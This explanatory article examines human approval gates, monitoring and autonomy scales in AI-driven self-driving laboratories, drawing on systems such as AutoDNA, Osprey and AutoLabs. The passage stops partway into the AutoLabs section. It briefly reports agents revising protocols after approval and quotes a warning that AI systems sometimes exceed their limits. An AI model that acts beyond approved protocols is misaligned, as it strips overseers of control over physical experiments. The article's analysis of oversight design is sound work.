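# Human approval gates in self-driving laboratories

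## What a self-driving laboratory is and where people can intervene

In a self-driving laboratory (SDL), software chooses the next experiment from earlier results and automated equipment carries it out. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists use SDLs to look for new materials, drug candidates or cheaper ways to make a protein, usually by trying many more combinations than a person could by hand. A campaign, meaning a series of experiments towards one objective under one set of limits, can run for days, including overnight with nobody in the room.

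People in a self-driving laboratory still choose the research question, stock supplies and repair the instruments. In some laboratories, a person must also approve an experiment before the equipment will start it. How much that approval can achieve, and what its drawbacks are, depends on where it falls in the experimental loop and on what the software is allowed to change afterwards.

The idea is older than the present wave of AI. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. King later helped build two "robot scientists", Adam and Eve. Adam chose and ran experiments to decide between competing hypotheses about yeast genes. Eve screened compounds for early drug discovery and used each set of results to decide which compounds to test next. King considers Eve the direct ancestor of today's self-driving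 laboratories. He has a stake in that claim, but the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026) also credits Adam and Eve with setting the template that later systems developed further.

### The experimental loop

Chemists usually divide the loop into four steps: design, make, test, analyse. R&D World's *A new roadmap for automation in synthetic biology* gives the synthetic biologists' version as design, build, test, learn. The worked example in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023), a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows what software and hardware each contribute. It searches for small dye-like molecules with particular properties, such as the light they absorb and how quickly light breaks them down.

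In the design step, software predicts which molecules might have those properties, plans a synthesis for each and arranges the reactions on plates with 96 small wells. Hardware carries out most of the make step, using a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a purpose-built reactor that heats whole plates. In the test step, the platform separates and identifies the products by chromatography and mass spectrometry and measures their properties. Software then analyses the measurements and updates its predictors for the next round of design.

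A central controller coordinates the system by sending short commands to four programs, each with its own group of instruments. Each program reports back that the operation succeeded, that the equipment was busy, or that it hit either an error it can recover from or one that requires a person.

The design step can use statistical software rather than a chatbot. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2021 system that used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next conditions to try. The system tuned an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations. The robots were in a government laboratory and received instructions remotely from a corporate partner's control system, so the software that chose the experiments and the staff who could reach the equipment belonged to different organisations.

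Newer laboratories often give design and analysis to an agent, a program built on a large language model that plans steps and calls tools, including tools that operate instruments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that applied OpenAI's GPT-5 to cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. According to WKNO FM's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), the project ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent, though the paper had not been peer reviewed. A person who spent one minute approving each experiment would have needed more than 500 hours. Two of Ginkgo's founders, Jason Kelly and Reshma Shetty, say people are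 still needed to supply the right questions and constraints.

The analysis step in this loop can go wrong as badly as the robots can, although people tend to worry more about the robots. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, an agent interprets results and proposes the next round. The laboratory reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned the claims and a correction followed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* In a closed loop, such a misreading does further damage because the next experiments build on it.

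### Fixed automation and autonomy

Laboratory robots predate self-driving laboratories. The first automated laboratory system, a blood analyser from the 1950s, performed the same steps on every sample. Canty and colleagues define automation as making a process occur without human intervention, and autonomy as using feedback and adaptive decision-making to give a system some control over how it acts. An autonomous system can work out its own instructions from a goal, whereas one that is only automated needs exact instructions. King similarly requires a self-driving laboratory to link the selection of experiments and the interpretation of results in a closed feedback loop.

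A robot that fills the same 96 wells every night is automated but not self-driving. A laboratory starts to become self-driving when software uses one night's results to choose what goes into the wells the next night.

Canty and colleagues argue that an autonomous laboratory can include people, since a person sometimes does a task more efficiently than a machine. They also distinguish autonomy from a high degree of automation, because a fully specified automatic process leaves no room for autonomy. Programs on the MIT platform can add or change tasks to get around an obstacle, which saves experiments that a rigid system would discard. The drawback they describe is that the completed workflow may differ substantially from the one the designer proposed.

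A protocol is the ordered, executable instructions for one experiment. Fixed automation runs the protocol a person approved, but an autonomous system may revise it after approval.

### Four kinds of human involvement

An approval gate is a point where the next action happens only if an authorised person approves it. Monitoring means watching a run that continues unless someone intervenes. An emergency stop halts equipment, or cuts off an agent's access to it, after a run has begun. A constraint is a limit that someone sets before the run, such as a maximum temperature, a list of allowed reagents or a cap on the number of injections into an instrument.

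People often use "human in the loop" for any of these arrangements, but they differ greatly in what happens if the person does nothing. At a gate, the run waits. With monitoring or a stop button, it continues. Under constraints, it also continues, but only within the limits.

The same answer applies to monitoring and the emergency stop. They are often used together, but a laboratory can have one without the other. It may have a stop button but nobody awake to press it, or a scientist may be watching a camera feed from home with no way to halt the robotic arm.

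Whether a step counts as an approval gate depends on what the equipment does when nobody responds, whatever the label on the screen. If a system messages a scientist's phone for approval of the next step but proceeds after ten minutes without a reply, this is monitoring rather than a gate. A run that shuts down unless the person watching presses a key every hour has, in effect, an hourly gate.

Some waiting has nothing to do with approval. When the MIT platform reports an error that requires a person, the affected work cannot continue, and any laboratory stops when it runs out of reagent. In these cases the person supplies labour, such as unjamming a gripper or refilling a bottle, and doesn't need to have looked at the experiment. At an approval gate, the run waits until an authorised person makes a decision about the next action.

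Constraints also have to come from somewhere. If a campaign cannot begin until a person has approved its limits, then that approval is itself a gate, placed one level higher: it covers every experiment inside the limits, where an ordinary gate covers one. (Whether anyone can judge a whole campaign in advance is a separate matter, which comes up later under campaign approval.)

### An invented example: 24 reactions overnight

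A chemist who wants a higher yield from a reaction might plan 24 versions of it, in four rounds of six. Each round takes three hours, and software uses the results to pick the temperature, catalyst and reaction time for the next. If the first round starts at 6 p.m. and the chemist leaves at 7 p.m., the last round can finish at 6 a.m., two hours before the chemist returns.

With a gate before every round, the chemist approves the first six reactions and goes home. At 9 p.m. the software proposes the next six, and the platform waits eleven hours for approval. The gate ensures that a person approves every reaction before it runs, but by morning the laboratory has done only a quarter of the work.

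If a camera feed replaces the gates, all 24 reactions finish by 6 a.m. But suppose a partly blocked needle starts delivering half the intended volume just after midnight, as round three begins. A chemist who is watching can step in. If the chemist is asleep, twelve reactions run with the wrong amounts, and the software designs the last six of them from bad data.

An emergency stop helps only if somebody notices a problem and can reach the control. For example, a worker on a late shift who smells solvent can press the button to halt the arm and the heaters. But the vials stay hot for a while, and one may hold a half-finished mixture, so pressing the button does not by itself make the bench safe.

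The chemist can also set constraints before leaving. In this campaign, they are a ceiling of 80 °C and a list of four permitted catalysts. Yields have been rising with temperature, so in round three the software proposes 95 °C. The control system blocks this, the software selects a temperature of 80 °C or lower, and the campaign continues without alerting anyone. Nobody checks during the night whether 80 °C was the right ceiling. If the laboratory requires a safety officer to approve the ceiling and the catalyst list before 6 p.m., that approval is the campaign's only gate, and it covers all 24 reactions.

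### Why a valid command can be dangerous

The request for 95 °C is valid as code because the command exists, its value is a number, and the heater can reach that temperature. But whether the vial can withstand that temperature depends on the solvent, the seal and what the robot added ten minutes earlier, none of which appears in the command.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), by researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and several other Chinese institutions, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the problem that AI software can write commands that are syntactically correct but physically unsafe to carry out. The causes it lists include wrong reaction conditions, steps in the wrong order and outdated safety knowledge, and the possible results include runaway heating, colliding equipment and toxic releases.

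Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, report a minor error in a real system. Their system, AutoDNA, runs experiments on DNA and RNA, and one of its agents writes the code that operates the instruments. While preparing a test for a particular genetic sequence, the agent left out a transfer of reagent, so the program would have run the heating and measuring instruments on empty wells. The agent found the mistake using the instruments' written descriptions. Missing it would probably have wasted little more than time. In the same experiment, the agent worked out without an explicit instruction that the tubes needed lids during heating, and it added the command to close them. The lids were needed to prevent evaporation, but with a reaction that gives off gas, the same command could cause a heated tube to explode.

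*Safe-SDL* attributes the gap to language models themselves, saying that they work by statistical pattern recognition and lack a causal understanding of physical processes. This seems too strong as a general diagnosis (the lids are a small piece of evidence against it), and the argument holds without it, since a tired chemist's typing error can pass a syntax check just as easily. A better model would make fewer dangerous requests, but a check that looks only at the command would still miss the ones that remained.

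A sound plan does not guarantee a sound experiment. Jiang and thirteen co-authors (2026), who built a protocol-writing system called ProtoPilot, argue that plausible protocol text is not enough, because the scientific intent, quantities, device limits and experimental feedback have to stay aligned through physical execution. The preprint *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a "reality gap" in biology that includes silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups. The blocked needle in the invented example falls into this gap, since it could have happened even if every command that night was correct.

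One response is to constrain the physical state of the laboratory instead of the text of commands. *Safe-SDL* does this with an operational design domain (ODD), a term from self-driving vehicles for the stated set of conditions within which a system may act without a person. Let *x* be a list of everything relevant about the laboratory at one moment, including temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of material, and progress through the procedure. Each limit becomes a function *c*(*x*) that must stay at or below zero. For a ceiling of 80 °C, *c*(*x*) is the measured temperature minus 80, so a reading of 75 gives −5 and passes, while 95 gives 15 and fails. The permitted region is the set of states that satisfy every limit. The check now accounts for the vial, provided that somebody thought of the relevant limit and the sensor works.

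A person at an approval gate faces the same difficulty. If they see only the protocol, they are also checking text, and must rely on what they already know about the lab bench.

### How little routine presence remains

AutoDNA, built by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, shows how far a laboratory can run without people in its routine work. A user types a request in ordinary language. One agent drafts a procedure with help from a second that searches the literature, and a third checks which reagents are in stock. A fourth writes the control code, and a fifth schedules the instruments, runs the code and reports the results. If the results fall short, the agents propose a change and repeat the process.

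To make this possible, the team turned each instrument's abilities into "atomic services", small commands described in plain language. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, the system also checks programs and tracks the state of the instruments, so software does much of the monitoring.

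The longest demonstration stored digital data in DNA and read it back. In their July 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues report that it took 162.9 hours, nearly seven days, and 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments, with topping up reagents the only manual work. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, gives the published version's count as 11,382 operations and notes that people still restock consumables and maintain the machines. These are the team's own figures for prepared equipment and a particular kind of experiment, so they give little indication of how the system would cope with an unfamiliar one. The step that wrote the data into DNA also reused a synthesis procedure that the system had worked out and stored earlier.

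By the do-nothing test, most of what people did during that week was labour. The run would eventually have stopped if nobody had refilled the reagents, but the people refilling them were not approving anything. Whoever stocks the reagents still has some control, intended or not, over what AutoDNA can do, because the agents discard procedures that call for reagents the laboratory does not have.

A gate at every step would be impractical, because the preprint's figures work out to about one step every 63 seconds, day and night. A gate for each procedure is more plausible, but the procedure can change after approval. While improving its method for making DNA, AutoDNA had no fixed list of variables to explore. It added a detergent and raised the concentration of several ingredients, including cobalt chloride, which is toxic, though the volumes are tiny. In another case, one user's experiment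 needed a heater that a second user's experiment had already taken. The agents rewrote the first experiment to use a thermal cycler, so an approval of the original version would have named the wrong instrument.

The value of an approval gate also depends on who approves the protocol. Wu and colleagues want AutoDNA to serve non-specialists, who may know what result they need but be unable to tell a safe procedure from a dangerous one. Asking such a user to approve the protocol would delay the run and add very little judgement.

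## How autonomy frameworks divide decisions between people and machines

Several research groups, and at least one company, have published scales that rank laboratories by how much they can do without people. Most have six levels, from 0 for manual work to 5 for a laboratory that runs its own research. The same number can mean very different things on different scales. At Level 3 on one scale, scientists still write every experimental plan, while on another, software interprets the results and chooses the next experiment, and people step in only when needed.

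Readers can't learn anything about approval gates from an autonomy level unless they know which decisions a person must make at that level and what the equipment does if that person doesn't respond. Few of the scales include both details.

### Where the levels come from

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) credits Sheridan and colleagues with the first levels of autonomy. It describes a scale from 1, where a person makes every decision, to 10, where a computer does, and adds that each task can have its own level.

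Autonomy scales for laboratories tend to borrow their numbering from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which defines six levels for cars, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy in any driving environment). A single number describes driving fairly well because driving is mostly one continuous task. But laboratory work involves separate decisions about what to test, how to test it, whether the mixture is safe and what the result means, and a person may keep one of these decisions while handing the rest to machines.

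A laboratory can also reach a high level of autonomy in a very small area, which is weak evidence about its level on other kinds of experiment. According to *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, the robot scientists Adam and Eve arguably reached Level 4. But the article compares such systems to cars on a closed test course, because they were fragile, narrow in scope and needed a lot of preparation.

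### What researchers wanted to keep

Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) based their scale in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* partly on what materials scientists said they wanted. Their spring 2023 survey drew 102 responses. Of the 55 researchers who described the slowest step in their laboratory work, 64% wanted to automate it.

Far fewer wanted to automate everything. Of the 54 experimentalists who answered the survey's question about which tasks should stay with people, 26% were comfortable with automating their full workflow. The rest wanted people to keep tasks such as forming hypotheses, interpreting data, designing experiments and adjusting a complex experiment as it ran. Some non-experts in automation also wanted to keep doing tasks that a machine could do, because they enjoyed them.

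Respondents preferred not to automate tasks they saw as unsafe, which surprised the team, who had expected safety to be a reason to automate. One concern was that a robot may not recognise that a hazardous material has escaped, which would put people at risk because they usually share a room with the robots.

The survey is limited evidence about approval gates because it asked which tasks people wanted to keep, not which actions should need permission. The answers also predate most of today's laboratory agents, and the team warns that recruiting by email and social media may have biased the results.

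Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* cites the same survey in support of autonomous laboratories. It reports that more than a quarter of researchers would automate their whole workflow, and attributes the others' reservations mainly to practical problems such as integrating equipment. Ginkgo has an interest in the technology, and its reading is generous, because Hung and colleagues found that the biggest concerns about full autonomy were whether a laboratory could interpret data properly, produce hypotheses and set objectives.

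### Levels that measure automation

Hung and colleagues propose a scale from L0 to L5 that covers five activities: physical execution, data analysis, data interpretation, decision-making, and communication between the steps. Each level sets a minimum for each activity, so the least automated activity limits the level of the whole laboratory.

One of their examples is a battery-testing project in which software analysed and interpreted the data and made the decisions, and machines did most of the physical work. Those features would qualify for L3, but the project rates only L2 because people still had to load the battery cells, start and end the cycling, and decide when the experiment was complete. Their L3 example is a test stand that runs an entire workflow automatically, with people only topping up the electrolyte.

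If the battery researchers had kept the manual start so that somebody would inspect each cell first, it would have been an approval gate. On this scale, it would probably still count as a missing link between two machines, and replacing it with an automatic trigger would raise the laboratory's level. A laboratory that wants a high rating therefore has a reason to remove its gates.

Readers also can't tell from the level who decides. Hung and colleagues say people are ultimately responsible for interpretation and decisions at L0 to L2, yet software did both in the L2 battery project. From L3 upwards, people step in "as necessary", which leaves open who judges when they are needed and whether the equipment waits for them.

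### Levels that describe permission

The six levels in *Safe-SDL* come closer to describing what the AI is permitted to do. At Level 0, people control everything and AI only advises. At Level 1, a person must approve each step. At Level 2, the AI acts while a person watches continuously. Level 3, called "bounded autonomy", lets the system act alone inside its operational design domain (ODD) with a person on standby. Level 4 lets it work autonomously for long periods with periodic human oversight. Level 5 is a theoretical endpoint that the paper describes as unachievable with present AI and regulation.

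Only Level 1, in which a person approves every step, clearly contains an approval gate. Moving to Level 2 removes all of these step-by-step approvals, but many real arrangements fall somewhere between the two levels. One is Osprey, a framework that *Safe-SDL* presents as an example of progressive autonomy. It requires a person to approve a whole plan before any hardware moves, which means fewer approvals than Level 1 and more than Level 2.

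Level 3 may include a gate that its description doesn't mention, if a person must approve the boundaries of the ODD before the system can start. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a similar arrangement more explicitly. Its agent chooses measurements within limits it cannot change, and nothing runs until a researcher approves the campaign.

It is also unclear what the person on standby must do. *Safe-SDL* calls for automatic escalation to a person when work nears the limits of its domain or encounters something new. This escalation is an approval gate only if the work pauses until the person responds; otherwise, it is just an alert.

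*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) has a similar ambiguity in its definition of L3, where machine-written procedures control the equipment but a human "authorizes key steps or resolves exceptions". Because of the "or", L3 includes both laboratories with approval gates at key steps and laboratories where people only resolve exceptions, which may run for weeks without human input.

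Verification can also come too late to be a gate. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which grades AI research in general from L0 to L4, calls its L2 "Human-Verified, AI-Executed". If the person checks the output after the experiment, the check protects the scientific record but can't change what happened during the experiment. The paper treats its levels as descriptions of who holds control and responsibility, which avoids the common mistake of assuming that a higher level is automatically better.

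### Large shared facilities and bioprocessing

Some autonomy scales address laboratories where full autonomy would be impractical. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes one for large shared facilities, such as the neutron and X-ray sources that visiting scientists book for 48 to 96 hours. The visitors have no time to train an agent on the real instrument, and a mistake can damage equipment that many other groups need.

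At Level 3 on this scale, the system looks for features that the user has defined, such as the place where a battery particle begins to fail. Some of these decisions are far too fast for a person to approve individually. For example, the instrument may have to follow a crack to within 100 nanometres, a distance the crack covers in a tenth of a second if it grows by one micrometre per second. Le Houx wants the whole loop, from reading the detector to moving the hardware, to take no more than a tenth of that time, or 10 milliseconds.

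At Level 3, a person takes over if the experiment leaves its ODD, if the data fall outside the range where the agent's model is reliable, or if the computation becomes too slow. The phrase "reversion to human control" doesn't specify whether the instrument pauses until that person takes over, and the difference matters a great deal.

At Level 4, an agent plans strategy across several samples, and the operator "retains veto power over significant deviations". Le Houx describes this as keeping a human in the loop, but the veto works as an approval gate only if the agent waits for the operator's answer before deviating.

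Le Houx also proposes testing the agent before it can send commands to an instrument. The agent must perform well in a simulated version of the facility without causing collisions or losing the beam. Like an approval gate, this test blocks action in advance, but it relies on a score instead of a person's judgement about a particular experiment. The scale as a whole is a proposal and has not yet been shown to make facilities safer.

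Le Houx considers Level 5, where the system forms hypotheses and tests them without human intervention, an unacceptable risk for shared national facilities. Le Houx's example of Level 5 is the A-Lab in Berkeley. But when outside researchers criticised the A-Lab's analysis of its materials, one of the scientists behind the lab replied that "A human in the loop is still required", Chemistry World reported. The two statements may be compatible, because Le Houx was describing how the experiments ran, while the scientist was discussing the quality of the analysis and conceded that people would have done it better.

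Bioprocessing uses living cells to make products such as medicines. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) adopt an existing autonomy scale for this field, from Level 0 (no autonomy) to Level 5 (an AI scientist). They place most current work at Levels 1 and 2 and expect future laboratories to mix levels, with a few core processes at Levels 3 to 5 and less common tasks at Levels 1 and 2 or done by hand. In their example, machines build microbial strains, grow them and measure the product, while people still remove some genes manually.

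The names of these levels, such as "partial autonomy" and "conditional autonomy", give little idea of who approves what. Helleckes and colleagues add more useful safeguards. They want explicit rules on when a system may act and when it may only suggest, and an enforced human checkpoint whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range. Such a checkpoint doesn't interrupt an ordinary overnight run. It is particularly difficult to use in bioprocessing, though, because the cells keep growing and using up their nutrients while the software is paused.

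### Comparing the decisive levels

The Ginkgo Bioworks scale is the clearest about planning but covers approval the least. At Level 3, scientists analyse the data, make a plan and submit it to an agent in ordinary language. Every experiment requires their plan, but they need not see the executable protocol that the agent makes from it. At Level 4, scientists only set a research direction, and the agent plans experiments and submits them "without any human intervention". The company lists "technical gates" for each level, but these are capabilities that a laboratory needs, such as running tens of different protocols at once, rather than points where a person gives permission.

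| Scale and level | What a person must decide | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Hung and colleagues, L2 | Varies: in the battery project, when to start and finish | In the battery project, the next test waits |
| Hung and colleagues, L3 | Nothing routine; people step in "as necessary" | Unclear |
| *Safe-SDL*, Level 1 | Whether each step may go ahead | The step waits |
| *Safe-SDL*, Level 2 | Whether to intervene | The run continues |
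| *Safe-SDL*, Level 3 | Nothing routine inside the ODD | The run continues inside the ODD; unclear at its edge |
| *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis*, L3 | Whether key steps may go ahead, or how to resolve exceptions | Depends which of the two applies |
| Le Houx, Level 3 | What to look for, and what to do outside the ODD | The run continues inside the ODD; unclear outside it |
| Le Houx, Level 4 | Whether to veto a significant change | Unclear |
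| Ginkgo Bioworks, Level 3 | The experimental plan | No new experiment starts |
| Ginkgo Bioworks, Level 4 | The research direction | The agent plans and submits experiments |

The five Level 3 rows have little in common beyond the number, so a hospital, insurer or funder that required laboratories to stay "at or below Level 3" would be requiring something different under each scale.

### Frameworks that assign roles

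Some researchers assign jobs to people and machines instead of defining numbered levels of autonomy. In *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, scientists set goals and constraints, agents help to plan and coordinate, and instruments run the experiments and report evidence that software can check. People then verify and interpret the results and "govern high-consequence decisions". These human duties remain as agents become more capable, whereas numbered scales tend to remove them at higher levels.

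The difficulty is identifying high-consequence decisions. If the agent identifies them, a person sees only the risks that the agent has recognised. King's advice has a similar weakness, because it relies on an AI scientist to recognise when a problem lies outside its validated domain and ask for human help or independent verification. The out-of-range checkpoint in bioprocessing is more dependable in this respect, because a sensor reading triggers it whether or not the agent detects a problem.

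Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, called self-driving laboratories a bad idea in an interview with the trade publication GEN. He said scientists should frame objectives, set constraints, interpret results and govern risks. AI can handle execution, but he recommends adding a rule to its instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

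Cong's rule would have required a person to agree to some of what AutoDNA did, such as when its agents departed from the protocol by moving one user's experiment from a heater to a thermal cycler. But the rule would probably also have stopped the run when an agent added the command to close the tube lids, a sensible step that nobody had written down. The rule also does not catch a dangerous step that is in the protocol, which is a serious gap if an agent wrote the protocol.

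It is also only a sentence in the agent's instructions. An agent that misreads or ignores it can still send the command unless another part of the system blocks it. Cong warned that AI systems sometimes exceed their limits and that users may trust them too much.

The most demanding proposal was published in *SLAS Technology*. As R&D World describes it, three specialised agents would design organisms, build them and analyse the results, while a fourth coordinated the work. The framework grades methods, analysis and hypotheses separately as assisted, partly automated or completely automated, so a laboratory can fully automate its data analysis while people still form the hypotheses. Even at the highest grade, people must validate every transition in the design-build-test-learn cycle and keep final authority over hypotheses.

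The cycle has four transitions, counting the return from learning to design. A project can need hundreds of cycles, and one with 200 would require 800 approvals if a person had to approve every transition. These approvals would also differ in value. Approval between design and build can prevent someone from making a dangerous organism, while approval between test and learn only allows data analysis to begin.

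In the invented example, the chemist has gone home by 9 p.m., when the software proposes six reactions at 70 °C, below the 80 °C ceiling. The reactions must wait under Level 1 of *Safe-SDL*, and also under the *SLAS Technology* proposal if validation means prior approval. They go ahead under Level 3 of *Safe-SDL* or Level 4 of Ginkgo's scale. Under Cong's rule, they start if the chemist's protocol lets the software choose any temperature up to 80 °C, but wait until morning if it lists only the temperatures for the first round.

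### Earning a higher level

Under *Safe-SDL*, a system can move from Level 2 to Level 3, where no human monitors it continuously, once it has a long enough record without incidents. The paper suggests "typically hundreds of successful operations". A safety incident or constraint violation automatically sends the system back down, and it can't advance again until people have found the root cause and verified the correction.

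Promotion on evidence is better than promotion by date. But a few hundred successes prove less than they seem to.

Suppose every run has the same probability *p* of an incident, and no run affects any other. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher incident rates make 300 clean runs even less likely, so a laboratory with that record has a 95% upper bound of roughly 1% on its incident rate.

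The same reasoning works for any number of runs. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%.

One per cent is a high rate for serious incidents. A laboratory that runs 24 reactions a night would have one about every four nights. The true rate could be much lower, but 300 clean runs are too few to show that.

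The record is almost uninformative about rare accidents. If a reaction explodes once in 10,000 runs, a laboratory has a 97% chance of completing 300 runs without an explosion. Lowering the upper bound on the explosion rate to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, or nearly three and a half years at 24 runs a night.

These figures also depend on what the laboratory counts as an "operation", the unit used in the promotion rule. AutoDNA's data-storage experiment took 9,365 hardware steps in nearly seven days. If each step counted, the system would have passed 300 operations in a little over five hours, whereas 300 complete experiments of that length would take more than five years.

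The runs also have to be independent. Three 96-well plates contain 288 reactions, but if the most likely cause of trouble is a bad bottle of reagent that affects a whole plate, the evidence is closer to three trials than to 288. With three clean trials, the upper bound on the incident rate is 63% per plate.

The most troublesome assumption is that conditions stay the same, because promotion itself changes them. At Level 2, a person is watching and can step in before a small fault becomes an incident, so a clean record reflects the performance of both the machine and the person. At Level 3, the person no longer watches constantly. A fairer record would count every time the monitor had to intervene as a failure. Conditions also change when engineers update the agent, or when the software moves on to reactions unlike those it has already tried, which is much of the purpose of a self-driving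 laboratory.

A laboratory must also detect its incidents. Contamination or a sample mix-up can leave a run looking successful, and undetected failures like these would lengthen the laboratory's incident-free record.

A system with a constant 1% incident rate has only a 5% chance of completing any particular set of 300 runs without an incident. But if the count can restart after every incident, the system will eventually complete 300 in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average. Requiring the laboratory to find and correct the cause of each incident reduces this problem if the correction works. If it doesn't, the laboratory can still meet the requirement by continuing to run the system, so it should report its total runs and incidents along with its latest streak.

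The rules for demotion also need more detail. When the software in the invented example requests 95 °C and the control system refuses, it isn't obvious whether that counts as a constraint violation. If it does, an optimiser that often requests out-of-range settings could lose its Level 3 status most nights. Staffing is also a problem, because a system that drops to Level 2 at 3 a.m. needs someone to watch it immediately and must stop if nobody is available.

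Automatic demotion may also discourage honest reporting, because staff who record an incident then have to sit with the machine. *Safe-SDL* relies on people to report near misses, which are much more common than accidents and often share their causes. Near misses can reveal a risk long before 30,000 runs have passed, but only for accidents that give some warning. Operators who often see a robot bump the rack learn something about the risk of broken vials, but little about whether two reagents will explode when first mixed.

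*Safe-SDL* recommends measuring incidents per operating hour and separating them by severity, which is better than a single count of all incidents. It also acknowledges that testing alone gives too little assurance for the most critical safety functions, and calls for mathematical proof that their software behaves as specified. The promotion rule makes no such exception for critical risks and applies the same "hundreds" to a laboratory that might spill salt water as to one that might release a toxic gas.

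## Approving a protocol before it runs

Until a system has proved reliable enough to run alone, someone has to approve its work in advance, either as a whole plan or one action at a time. A plan shows how the steps fit together, but some of the numbers may not be known yet. A request to approve a single action can include the exact numbers, but it gives the reviewer less context, and one experiment may involve hundreds of actions.

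### From proposal to release

Before round two of the invented overnight campaign, the software might pick six sets of conditions, and an agent would turn them into a protocol that lists which vial gets which catalyst, how much solvent to add and when to start heating. At the gate, the control program would hold the protocol and show it to the chemist as a table of amounts, a list of steps or the code itself. The chemist could approve, edit or reject it. The program would release the protocol to the robot only after approval.

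The approval can lose its value in several ways. The chemist may see a summary that leaves out something in the code. If the agent corrects the protocol while the chemist is reading, the robot may receive a version that nobody has approved. It may also be unclear whether "approve" on the screen covers only these six reactions or everything the agent does until the chemist logs out.

Under a strict gate, approval applies to only one exact version of the protocol, so any later edit requires another review. Software can enforce this with an authorization token, which lets one specified command pass to the hardware.

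### Approving a whole plan with Osprey

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes a framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for agents that operate complex equipment. Many agents choose one tool, look at the result and then choose the next. The team argues that this leaves few natural points for a person to step in before a costly or irreversible action. Osprey instead writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, listing what each step needs and produces.

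When plan approval is on, Osprey pauses and displays the plan, and the user can approve, edit or reject individual steps. It also saves the state of the work so that it can resume from the same point after the user responds.

*Safe-SDL* presents this approval as a requirement, but Hellert and colleagues call it optional. Users can turn it on during a session by typing "/planning:on", and the framework also allows fully automated execution. A separate rule requires explicit human approval "under policy" for commands that change something in a control system, but not for analyses that only read data. So the description in *Safe-SDL* fits a facility that has chosen to require approval, but not every installation of Osprey.

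In the control room of the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, for example, a person must explicitly approve every step that controls the particle accelerator, and operators can review and change the plan before it starts. The accelerator supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations.

The team's demonstration there involved insertion devices, arrays of magnets that make the electron beam give off X-rays. Operators adjust each device by changing the gap between its magnets. A user asked Osprey to look up the largest and smallest gaps from a three-day period, then write a script to move each device across that range and back while measuring the beam size. The user specified 30 points, a five-second wait after each move, and five measurements at five per second.

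Each device therefore takes about 60 moves and six minutes of waiting and measuring. An operator who had to approve every move would answer a prompt roughly every six seconds. The "step" that needs approval is probably the whole script, since the team also reports that the sweep ran without an operator steering it.

The demonstration also shows why approving the plan may not be enough. Osprey writes the plan before it searches the archive, so the plan cannot contain the two gap values. Osprey finds them while carrying out the plan, and a language model then writes them into the measurement script. Someone who approved only the plan would have agreed to move the magnets across their recent range without seeing either end of it. Osprey can pause again to show the generated code, so the reviewer can check the values.

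Osprey can also write a new plan when a step fails, but Hellert and colleagues don't explain whether the new plan goes back to the reviewer. At the Advanced Light Source, the separate approval for control steps should catch any new command to the machine. A laboratory that relied on plan approval alone would need to settle this before using Osprey.

The paper reports one successful sweep, which is good evidence that a plan-level gate can operate at a working facility. It does not report how many plans operators corrected or rejected, so it does not show how many mistakes the gate prevents.

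### AutoLabs and the limits of self-checking

There is much more data on the quality of the protocols that reach a reviewer. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) tested a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a chemist's request into instructions for the Big Kahuna, a robot that prepares many small samples at once. A supervisor agent talks to the user and delegates work to five other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, plan operations such as heating and stirring, and write out the final steps.

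The team compared 20 configurations of the system. They differed in whether they used one agent or several, which agents used a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in stages), whether the agents could call calculation tools, and how the system checked its own work. Each configuration ran ten times on each of five benchmark experiments, for a total of 1,000 runs. The easiest experiment was a set of eight calibration samples, which took six steps in an expert's protocol. The hardest involved reactions of different lengths and required moving vials between plates. No person helped during these tests. Whenever an agent asked a question, it received the same reply, "Please use your best judgment and proceed".

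The team scored each protocol against the expert's version. For the steps, they used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's steps that also appear in the expert's protocol) and recall (the share of the expert's steps that the agent included):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

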